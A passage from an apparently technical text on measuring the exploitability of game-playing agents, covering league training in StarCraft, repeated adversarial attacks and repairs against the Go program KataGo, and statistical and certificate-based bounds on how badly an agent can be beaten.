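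After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested the two main agents against every player in both leagues. The copy of AlphaStar won 1% of games against its toughest opponent, and ROA-Star won 44% against its own. The relative population performance was 78% for ROA-Star's league and 22% for the copy's.

The copy of AlphaStar had a serious weakness, since at least one opponent held it to a 1% win rate. The original AlphaStar trained with far more computation and may have been less vulnerable. ROA-Star's 44% is much weaker evidence of a weakness. Each pair played 100 games, so 44% is only slightly more than one standard error below an even score, and the worst result against several hundred opponents is likely to be low partly by chance. ROA-Star may have had no weakness against any of these players, but it had also trained against many of them.

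A further test let human opponents learn. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could watch recordings between games and had a week's break halfway through. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that none of them found a strategy that consistently beat it. But ROA-Star was ahead of all three at first, so the two who drew must have won more than half of their later games. Twenty games each are too few to tell whether they would have kept improving.

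### Smaller leagues and later work

Han and colleagues, also at Tencent, had earlier tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league for Zerg players, using a training system about 50 times slower than AlphaStar's. Under AlphaStar's time limits, a single exploiter attempt would have taken more than ten days. When the team shortened the attempts, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training continued. Within five days, the whole league was producing mostly the same five types of unit.

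TStarBot-X uses different exploiters from AlphaStar's. Some start from one of six networks that imitate particular human strategies, so they are more varied from the start. Others continue from an earlier exploiter, which gives them more training in total. One version continues from the exploiter that does best against the main agent, and another from one that wins between 20% and 50% of games. The resulting league used many more types of unit. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes a way to train exploiters with less data.

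The main agent in TStarBot-X also adapted too closely to an exploiter. For a time, it built anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw its opponent wall off a base, even if it had seen no sign of flying units. A strong exploiter in the league was walling off its base and then attacking early by air. The defence worked against that exploiter but would waste resources against an opponent who built a wall for another reason.

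Training against learned opponents also helped in a small game in which several agents share a resource and some try to take more than their share. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compares agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters with agents trained against one fixed, greedy opponent. On the study's own exploitability scale, where an unprotected group scores 6, agents trained against the pool scored 1.20 to 1.51, and those trained against the fixed opponent scored 1.90 to 2.24. The fixed opponent always claimed the resource, so agents trained against it did not learn when to resist and when to give way.

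### Why the finished agent needs a new exploiter

When a league exploiter finds a weakness, the main agent trains until it no longer loses to that exploiter. The weaknesses that remain at the end are those that exploiters of this kind did not find or that the main agent has forgotten how to defend. The final results against the league therefore show how well the main agent fixed the weaknesses the exploiters found, and they probably understate how often a different kind of opponent could beat it.

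An exploiter's winnings against a frozen copy of the main agent give a lower bound on that copy's exploitability. But the bound doesn't apply to later versions, because the main agent keeps learning.

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) directly compares league opponents with new exploiters. It first reported the Street Fighter II results that also appear in *Reinforcement Learning*. New exploiters won 94% of matches against the league-trained agents. The league was modelled on AlphaStar's, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. At one stage of training, the left-hand main agent beat every right-hand agent in the league except the current main agent.

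This league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, so the 94% is not an estimate for AlphaStar. But it shows that an agent can do well against its own league and still lose almost every match to a new opponent. The new exploiters used PPO, the same basic algorithm as the league.

A tester who wants an independent result should freeze the final agent and train new exploiters that have never influenced it. To address the league's limits, some could start from a copy of the agent and others from a policy trained on human play, without the penalty for departing from it. Each should train for much longer than a league exploiter. If the developers then train the agent against one of these exploiters, they need a new one for the next test.

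Each of AlphaStar's twelve agents used 32 of Google's TPU processors for 44 days. Training one new exploiter with the same resources against a single finished main agent would have increased the league's total compute by only a twelfth.

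## Repairing a weakness and testing again: the case of Go

Once an exploiter finds a weakness, the developer can try to repair it, and the tester then has to check the repair. The best-documented example is KataGo. Between 2022 and 2024, its developer, David Wu, and the researchers attacking it went through several rounds of attack and repair. The repairs largely stopped the attacks they were designed for, but each time the researchers trained a new adversary that beat the repaired program.

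In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### The first attack and its repair

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained with their gray-box access to KataGo took 20 GPU-days, about 0.13% of their estimate for training KataGo, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network playing without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing as well. KataGo lost because computer scoring gave it no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. After KataGo's last move, the network predicted a win by about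 134 points on average, but the adversary's pass ended the game with KataGo losing by 86.

This resembles the scoring exploit against AlphaZero, and it was easy to block. Wang and colleagues changed the code so that KataGo could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program won about 46% of 2,000 games against the unpatched one, so the change weakened it slightly.

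The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, neither player should fill the last shared liberties, because whoever does so first loses her stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched program had to place a stone. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the patched program, but lost to the original program.

The team then trained another adversary against the patched program and found the much more serious cyclic attack. The table compares the two main attacks on the unpatched program.

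| KataGo's search per move | Pass attack wins | Cyclic attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 visits | 15% | – |
| 4,096 visits | – | 97% |
| 1 million visits | – | 82% |
| 10 million visits | – | 72% |

The pass attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at about 128 visits or more, so of the two attacks, only the cyclic attack beats it at that level. The patch did not cause the cyclic weakness, since the attack also works without it.

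### What KataGo misjudges

In the attack described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its remaining liberties and captures it. The ring is usually so large that its loss decides the game.

KataGo has many chances to prevent this by capturing the group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no way out. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur who took over at that point would find the right move almost every time. KataGo plays elsewhere because its network evaluates the ring as safe. The network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the ring.

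Search helps when it reaches far enough ahead to include the capture of the ring. But KataGo's decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, and an attacker can increase the number of moves in between. If the attacker's outer groups have plenty of liberties, KataGo can't save the ring by quickly capturing one of them when its search finally detects the danger.

Tseng and colleagues isolated the error with a position on an 11×11 board that Black is winning. A Go program they had trained gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the program's estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right, so the program had misjudged the ring and not the rest of the position.

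Wang and colleagues also examined the activations inside KataGo's network, which the attack did not require. They compared a position containing a ring with the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. These results suggest where the mistake occurs but do not explain why.

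### Do such positions matter in practice?

A player who uses KataGo only for advice about ordinary positions could reasonably object that positions like these almost never arise in normal play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

However, an opponent can create these positions on purpose. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who learned the attack from the adversary's games, won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

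The trained adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo understate how common the weakness is among Go programs, because the adversary planned its moves as if it were facing KataGo. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new opponent.

Gaps left by self-play can matter in ordinary games too. KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from positions that self-play would otherwise rarely reach, including some from a difficult opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. Tseng and colleagues trained the program from the 11×11 example without these positions. Ryan Li, a professional player, used the Flying Dagger against this program, gained a large early advantage and won. He lost a second game, in which he had agreed not to use it.

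### Three defences

**Training on attack positions.** In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

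Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 network with two adversaries, one using another version of the cyclic attack and the other using a new "gift attack". In the gift attack, as *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then tries to recapture. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents this, and an adversary group that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

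In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds a larger, longer ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the repaired KataGo. During each repair, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Each adversary continued training from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters regularly restarted.

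KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, although it kept losing a few games. After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. Both won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096.

One of these two adversaries exploits a normally reliable shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. If the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays at the other and stays connected. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring containing these joints, then threatens to cut one. KataGo connects it, but the connecting move leaves the ring with only one liberty, so the adversary captures the ring on the next move.

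KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits.

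The original adversary, which had never played against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays opponents of equal strength and similar habits may never explore the positions the adversary exploits. Both their transformer and a convolutional network they trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made them stronger.

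### Why the old adversary is not enough

The table compares each repair's results against an old adversary and a newly trained one. The visits in brackets are the defended program's. The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one was built on.

| Defended program | Old adversary wins | New adversary wins | Added training (GPU-days) | Total, as a share of the program's training |
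|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the pass patch | 0% (no search) | 96% (4,096) | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 293 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 1,005 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

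A tester who used only the old adversaries would have concluded that every repair worked. The results against those adversaries show that the program learned to handle one opponent's version of the attack. The versions look much alike to people, and someone who can stop one can probably stop them all. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu doubted that the particular version an adversary happens to find means much. Still, the repaired networks failed to apply what they had learned to the next version.

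The new adversary's starting point also affects which attacks it finds. Continuing from a successful cyclic adversary mostly produced more cyclic attacks. The gift attack came from an adversary that started from an early version of the original, before it had learned the cyclic attack, so testers should try both starting points. They can also use adversaries trained against other programs, which takes almost no extra work. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, even though it had never played that network before.

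Testing a repair against one new adversary may not be enough. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversaries did badly against KataGo when it used 16 visits or more, so the repair might have looked successful if the project had ended after round eight. But the ninth adversary also beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, so the three weak adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

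### What a new exploit costs

A repair can be worthwhile even if a new adversary beats it, because the attack may require much more compute. To measure the increase, the tester has to compare attacks at similar win rates and search budgets. The original cyclic adversary needed about 750 GPU-days to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with only the pass patch. After the nine rounds of repair, the new adversary needed a total of 7,337 GPU-days, nearly ten times as many, to win 59% at the same number of visits.

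The nine rounds gave little protection at low search budgets. A separately trained adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to beat undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4% even after 1,401 GPU-days. The repair therefore mainly protects a program when it runs long searches.

The attacks on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks show why the computation used in an attack is only an upper limit on the amount required. Both attacks started from the same adversary, but the first took almost four times as much additional training as the second. The second adversary also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games compared with 27% for the first. The first attack therefore used far more computation than necessary, and the lower amount used in the second doesn't mean that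 KataGo became easier to attack.

Percentages can also mislead, so a report should give the computation in GPU-days too. The attack on the transformer used 467% of the computation used to train the program, which makes the program look robust. But the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, and most of the attack's computation went into the original adversary, which already existed. Someone who had that adversary needed only 409 more GPU-days.

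Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo. Most of the compute in this kind of defence goes into finding attacks, and teaching the program to resist a known attack takes comparatively little.

A tester can also measure how much human effort an attack requires. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December 2023 cyclic attack against KataGo at 512 visits. When he copied the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He found the transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. He could make the gift attack work only when KataGo used a single visit, because with more visits the attack requires very precise control over what KataGo searches.

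### Checking ordinary strength

A repair can weaken a program's normal play, so the tester should also play the repaired version against the original. After the nine rounds, KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker at 4,096 visits and lost 66% of its games to the version without the repairs. It was still much stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness. In their preliminary experiments, training on too much data from games against the adversary caused large drops in strength.

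Wu used far fewer attack positions, and KataGo's main networks continued to improve. The May 2024 version was slightly stronger than the December 2023 version in ordinary play. But the small share of attack positions may also have limited how well KataGo learned to defend against these attacks.

Tseng and colleagues also compare how much extra search a program needs to overcome an adversary and to overcome a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Every defended program needed more to overcome its strongest adversary. A tester who measured only ordinary strength would therefore overestimate how much protection longer searches provide.

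### Robustness since May 2024

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. With 65,536 visits a move, far more than it needs to beat any human, it still lost 56% of games to a newly trained adversary. Also in May 2024, KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, because they would first have had to adapt their software.

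As of October 2026, their study still appears to be the latest published attempt to break a defended Go program with newly trained adversaries. It doesn't show whether KataGo's later networks are robust. The larger design of those networks alone is not strong evidence of robustness, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first cyclic attack beat it.

Tseng and colleagues also describe a 2024 program from another group that combines convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of positions from the original attack better than a purely convolutional network did, but it still made mistakes. This test can't show how the program would fare against an opponent trained to beat it.

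For future repairs, Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest letting the program update itself while an adversary is learning to exploit it. This might protect it better than a fixed repair, but testing a frozen copy would no longer measure the whole defence.

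## What a failed attack proves, and how to get an upper bound

A tester whose attack fails could conclude, from weakest to strongest, that this opponent did not win, that no opponent within the same budget wins, or that no opponent wins at all. Only the strongest conclusion puts an upper limit on exploitability, and failed attacks alone cannot establish it, however many there are.

### This opponent did not win

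Suppose an agent plays 1,000 independent games against one opponent and loses none. If its chance of losing each game were p, the probability of no losses would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent loses less than 0.3% of its games to this opponent. For n games without a loss, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. If the agent had lost two of the 1,000 games, the limit would be about 0.63%.

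The calculation assumes that neither player changes and that the games are independent. If neither player acts at random and the game involves no chance, all 1,000 games are identical, and the last 999 provide no further evidence. In poker, where even a perfect player loses many hands, the tester needs a confidence interval for the average winnings instead of a count of losses.

Testing more opponents helps less than one might expect. A tester who makes this statement about ten opponents, and wants 95% confidence that all ten statements are true, has to raise each limit to 0.53%. She could instead draw 1,000 opponents at random from a large population and play each once. If the agent never loses, its average loss rate across the population is probably below 0.3%. The population could still include opponents that win every time, as long as they are rare. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing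 Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents, which win by exploiting those opponents' quirks and are easy to exploit themselves.

### No opponent within this budget wins

Similar arithmetic applies to training runs. If 20 runs with different random seeds all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that runs of the same kind succeed less than 14% of the time. But this bound covers only one training method with one group of settings. A claim about the budget has to cover every method that uses the same amount of computation, including methods nobody has thought of.

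Attacks often fail because of the attacker's limitations more than the agent's strength. This was probably the case in the chess attack on AlphaZero and in three of the nine rounds against KataGo.

A tester can check her method by planting a weakness in a copy of the agent and attacking the copy. If the method misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original agent is very weak evidence that the original has no weaknesses. If it finds the planted weakness, she has some reason to think it would have found others of the same kind and size.

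For some specially designed agents, theory can rule out every efficient attack. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) considers agents that choose each move from the recent history of play. Such an agent could do this with a pseudo-random function, a rule with a secret key whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. In repeated matching pennies, an efficient opponent without the key could do hardly better than break even, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

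However, the key determines all the agent's moves, so an opponent who had it would win every round. If the whole match counts as one game, the agent is as exploitable as possible, even though no efficient opponent can learn to beat it from play. A claim that no opponent within a given budget can beat an agent can therefore be true even if the agent has a severe weakness.

### Why game results cannot rule out every opponent

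A hypothetical agent for a board game with no chance or hidden information plays perfectly, except that it resigns if its opponent's first ten moves follow one particular sequence. With 20 options for each move, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences. An opponent who knows the right one wins every game from either seat, so the agent is maximally exploitable.

A tester who plays a billion games with random openings has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the sequence. Trying every possible sequence at a thousand games a second would take more than 300 years. A learning opponent does no better, because getting nine moves right earns it no more than getting none right. Until someone completes the sequence, the agent behaves exactly as a perfect agent would, so nobody can tell the two apart from the results.

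Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* uses the same idea in a proof about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player cooperates or defects in every round. The agent defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence, then cooperates as long as the opponent defects. The opponent scores at most 1 a round before finding the sequence and 4 a round afterwards. An agent with n internal states can store a sequence of n − 1 moves, and for any search method, some sequence of that length stays hidden for the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. That is 1,024 rounds with 11 states and about a trillion with 41.

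Several assumptions would defeat the board-game example:

- **The game is small.** If the secret sequence had three moves instead of ten, there would be only 8,000 possibilities, and the tester could try them all.
- **The agent's behaviour is smooth.** If each correct move made the agent play slightly worse, the tester could find the moves one at a time, in at most 200 trials.
- **The tester can look up the agent's action probabilities.** She can then calculate a best response without playing any games. At a million look-ups a second, covering 10¹³ positions would take about four months. Each extra move in the sequence multiplies the time by 20, so this works only if the game is also fairly small.

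Looking up an agent's move probabilities also exposes rare random mistakes. If the agent makes a losing move one time in a million in some position, a thousand games from that position will almost certainly not include it, but a single look-up will show it.

The difficulty of learning to beat an agent also depends on the game's payoffs. Fortnow and Whang prove that in repeated matching pennies, an opponent can learn to beat any deterministic finite-state agent in a number of rounds polynomial in the agent's number of states. The agent can't withhold a reward until it sees a password, because an opponent who predicts its move can win whatever that move is. Each wrong prediction also gives the opponent information about the agent.

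Freund and colleagues prove a related result for other repeated games. They consider agents whose state changes are deterministic, though their actions may be random. Their opponent learns to play nearly optimally against such an agent in a reasonable time if random play soon takes the agent through all its internal states. An agent with a long password fails this condition, since random play takes exponentially long to reach the state in which it cooperates.

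Self-play is unlikely to produce a flaw as arbitrary as a secret sequence, though a developer could add one deliberately. KataGo's misjudgement of rings affects a family of positions, so a search has many ways to find it. This gives us reason to expect attacks to succeed when an agent has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the agent has none.

### Exact calculation as an upper bound

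An exact best-response calculation gives an upper bound as well as a lower one, because it covers every policy the opponent could use. Bowling and colleagues used this method to measure the exploitability of Cepheus. It works for any policy, including a neural network's, if the game is small enough and the tester can look up the action probabilities at every information set.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe an agent that runs this calculation on itself during play. It starts with a near-equilibrium strategy, watches for its opponent's mistakes, and computes new strategies to exploit them. Because any such change can make the agent exploitable, before using a new strategy it calculates how much a best response to it would win beyond the game value. In their main Leduc experiments, the agent rejects the strategy if that amount is more than 0.15 chips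 a hand.

The check does not use the agent's model of its opponent, so a mistake in the model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push the shortfall above the limit. Li and Huang compared the agent with a program that learned about its opponents in the same way but switched at random between an equilibrium strategy and a best response to its model, without a check. At its worst, that program's strategy had a shortfall of 2.04 chips a hand, almost 14 times the limit.

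Li and Huang also tested their agent against an opponent that computed a new exact best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. The agent's worst expected loss was 0.0633 a hand, which matched its calculated limit for that strategy. Without the 0.15 limit, the agent lost an average of 1.79 a hand to the same kind of opponent. In three small games, none of the 36,000 audited hands had an expected loss above the calculated limit. Since the limit is mathematically proven, these audits mainly test the code.

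The calculation subtracts an approximate game value, so the tester has to add the largest possible error in that value to the upper bound. Testing policies for both seats removes the need for this correction, because the game values cancel in NashConv. The check took 3 milliseconds in Leduc and 22 milliseconds in a small version of Liar's Dice, while computing a new strategy took several seconds.

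### Regret bounds from training

Some training algorithms come with a theorem that limits exploitability without a best-response calculation. It concerns regret. After T rounds of training, a player's regret is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned in those rounds and what she actually earned. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two players' regrets, and let A be player 1's average earnings per round, so that player 2's are −A. Write π̄₁ and π̄₂ for their average policies, and b₁ and b₂ for the best responses to π̄₂ and π̄₁. Then

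R₁ / T = u₁(b₁, π̄₂) − A

R₂ / T = u₂(π̄₁, b₂) + A

When the two lines are added, A cancels and the best responses' earnings remain:

NashConv(π̄₁, π̄₂) = (R₁ + R₂) / T

If the theorem guarantees that neither regret exceeds R, then NashConv ≤ 2R / T. Zhang and Sandholm's *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) states that CFR's regret grows no faster than √T. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

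To apply the formula to rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players choose rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. Every round is a tie, but always playing paper would have earned 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 in total. Each player's regret is therefore 1, and NashConv is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. The players' average policy is rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. This is the same policy as the flawed agent in the first worked example, whose NashConv was also 0.50.

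After only three rounds, both regrets would have been zero and the average policy would have been an exact equilibrium, but the latest policy, always scissors, would still have lost every game to rock. The bound therefore applies only to the average policy. In games with several moves, the average must also give each policy more weight at the information sets that policy is more likely to reach.

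In large games, the theorem's bound on regret is usually too large to be useful. Zhang and Sandholm note that these worst-case bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of information sets. With 10¹³ information sets, roughly the size of limit hold'em after merging equivalent hands, training would need about 10²⁶ rounds before the bound fell below the largest possible payoff. A program could measure the actual regrets instead, but this requires a pass through the whole game, as a best-response calculation does.

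The theorem also stops applying when a neural network replaces the stored policy. A network only approximates the regrets or the average policy, and nobody can measure its errors at information sets the program never visits. Developers also often deploy the latest network instead of an average. If the program trained in an abstraction, the bound applies only to the abstraction, not to the real game.

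Many self-play methods don't control regret. Zhang and Sandholm wrote in 2020 that deep reinforcement learning lacked exploitability guarantees even with unlimited samples and computation. Later theorems about regularised policy-gradient learning improve on this, but a theorem about how quickly a method approaches equilibrium doesn't measure how close a particular network is to it. A regret bound can certify the average policy that an algorithm has built, but a tester who is given only a network can't use one to certify that network.

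### Certificates for partly explored games

A tester can sometimes prove an upper bound without exploring the whole game. Suppose an opponent can go left or right. The tester has explored everything on the left and knows the opponent can win at most 0.1 there. She hasn't explored the right, but the rules guarantee the opponent loses at least 0.2 there. The opponent can't win more than 0.1 on either side, so 0.1 is a valid upper bound. If the opponent might win as much as 1 on the right, the bound stays at 1 until she explores that side.

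*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) presents a general method based on this idea. A certificate consists of the explored part of the game, limits on the payoffs in the unexplored branches, and a policy for each player in the explored part. To check it, a program computes a best response for each seat, counting every unexplored branch at the highest payoff the responding player could get there. The sum of the two results is an upper bound on NashConv. Zhang and Sandholm prove that this bound holds in the full game whatever the players do in the unexplored branches. The check takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

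Their algorithm builds a certificate as follows:

1. It starts with only the first position of the game.
2. It solves the explored part twice, once with every unexplored branch counted at player 1's lowest possible payoff and once with her highest.
3. It takes player 1's policy from the solution with her lowest payoffs and player 2's from the solution with her highest, so that each policy prepares for the worst. The difference between the two game values is the upper bound on NashConv.
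4. It then takes each player's policy from the other solution, in which that player hopes for the best. It explores the branches that these two optimistic policies reach, and returns to step 2. If they reach none, the bound is zero and the algorithm stops.

Zhang and Sandholm ran the algorithm until it found exact equilibria. The table lists some of their largest games. The last column gives the share of nodes (points in the game tree) that remained after they removed those the proof didn't need.

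| Game | Nodes in the full game | Share in the certificate | Share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, open bids | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, hidden bids, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc allows unlimited raises, so the full game is infinite. The figure in the table includes only lines with up to 12 raises in a row. The algorithm solved the full game from a few hundred thousand nodes and never had to explore a longer line.

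Certificates are small in games with open information because a proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Under suitable conditions, a certificate's size is about the square root of the number of ways the game can end. Hidden information can remove this advantage. Zhang and Sandholm construct a repeated form of matching pennies in which only one player learns the other's earlier moves. When the allowed error is small, any certificate for this game must include almost the whole game tree. They also prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to find a certificate in less than exponential time relative to the size of the smallest one.

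Even a small share of a large game is too much to explore. For example, 0.2% of the decision points in no-limit hold'em is more than 10¹⁵⁷ points.

### Can a certificate cover a given network?

In principle, the certificate check works for any policy whose action probabilities the tester can look up, but Zhang and Sandholm's experiments certify only strategies that their own algorithm computed. That algorithm chooses policies that make the proof short, while a tester has to accept the network's policy as it is. They leave open how to find the smallest certificate for a given strategy.

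Most networks also give every legal action some probability, so an exact certificate may have to cover the whole game. An approximate certificate can leave out a branch that the agent enters only one time in a million, because the omission adds at most a millionth of the payoff range to the bound, but many such omissions can add up.

She can't leave out branches that the opponent can choose to enter. In the board-game example, if each player makes ten moves, there are about 10²⁶ ways to play the game. A certificate for the agent needs to cover about 10¹³ of them, one for each sequence of the opponent's moves. The agent's secret sequence can't make the bound too low, because the bound stays at its maximum until the program has examined every sequence. But this takes as much work as trying every sequence in play.

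In *Finding and Certifying*, Zhang and Sandholm extend the method to games whose rules are available only through a simulator. "Black-box" in the paper's title refers to the game, not the agent. The program can play the game from the start, but it doesn't know the probabilities of chance events and can't jump to positions of its choice. It estimates each probability from the games it has played and widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error. With two players and a single coin toss, their formula gives a margin of about 24% of the payoff range after 100 games and 3.2% after 10,000. After t games, the probability that the bound is wrong is at most 2/t².

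Zhang and Sandholm tested this version on four-card Goofspiel, with 54,421 nodes, and a version of 13-rank Leduc, with 166,366 nodes. In both, the program needed fewer games than there were nodes to prove that NashConv was below the full width of the payoff range (20 in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc), which is a low standard. They prove that no method with this kind of access and guarantee can shrink the bound faster than √(log T / T), where T is the number of games. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes over 100 times as many games.

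### What zero exploitability leaves open

Zero exploitability guarantees only that the agent at least breaks even on average over the two seats. The agent can still lose individual games through bad luck. It may also win far less than it could from weak opponents, as the near-equilibrium policy did against the A2C agent in Leduc. A similar policy did better in Liar's Dice, winning 87% of the available reward in a test by Timbers and colleagues.

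The guarantee covers only what the payoff includes. If a Go program receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its payoff stays the same when it wastes its opponent's time or gives away points in a game it is certain to win. A poker program could insult people in the chat window and still have zero exploitability. To test this behavior, the tester has to include it in the payoff or measure it separately.

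An agent that no opponent can exploit may still be a poor partner. Freund and colleagues describe a game called contract, in which each player decides whether to sign and the learner earns 1 only if both sign. If the other player has the same payoff, two agents that never sign are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by signing alone. Their NashConv is zero, but they earn nothing, while two agents that always sign earn 1 each.

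A small rule change can end the guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move a third of the time has zero exploitability. If a win with rock now counts double, an opponent who always plays rock gains 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time. The agent's exploitability is then 1/3, although its policy hasn't changed. The new equilibrium is to play paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each.

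The agent may also receive information that is not part of the game. Suppose a poker program plays perfectly unless its opponent's account has a certain ten-letter name. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ten-letter names, so a tester is unlikely to try the right one and find the flaw. An exact exploitability calculation would also miss the flaw if it used only the actions the program takes against the tester's own account name.

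Treating the choice of name as the opponent's first move makes the flaw count towards exploitability, but it also makes the game much larger. Hiding the name from the agent is simpler. The same applies to the date, the server's address and anything else the agent doesn't need to play.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

Hidden flaws are hard to rule out, which is one argument for giving testers access to an agent's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors run stronger attacks, interpret a model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also recommend giving auditors information about how developers trained and deployed the system, which helps them design more targeted tests.

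The agents with hidden weaknesses support this argument. The sequence in Fortnow and Whang's 11-state agent can stay hidden for 1,024 rounds of play, but anyone with a diagram of the agent's states can read it immediately. No efficient opponent can exploit the agent that uses a pseudo-random function without finding its key. Access to the code can also show whether the network ever receives an opponent's name, which would be hard to establish from games.

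The argument for behavioural evidence is that exploitability, by definition, depends only on the agent's action probabilities. Two agents with the same probabilities at every information set have the same exploitability, even if their weights differ. If a tester has all these probabilities and has calculated a best response, internal evidence can't change the result. A successful attack, such as the one on KataGo, also proves a lower bound on exploitability, even if no one can explain why the agent lost.

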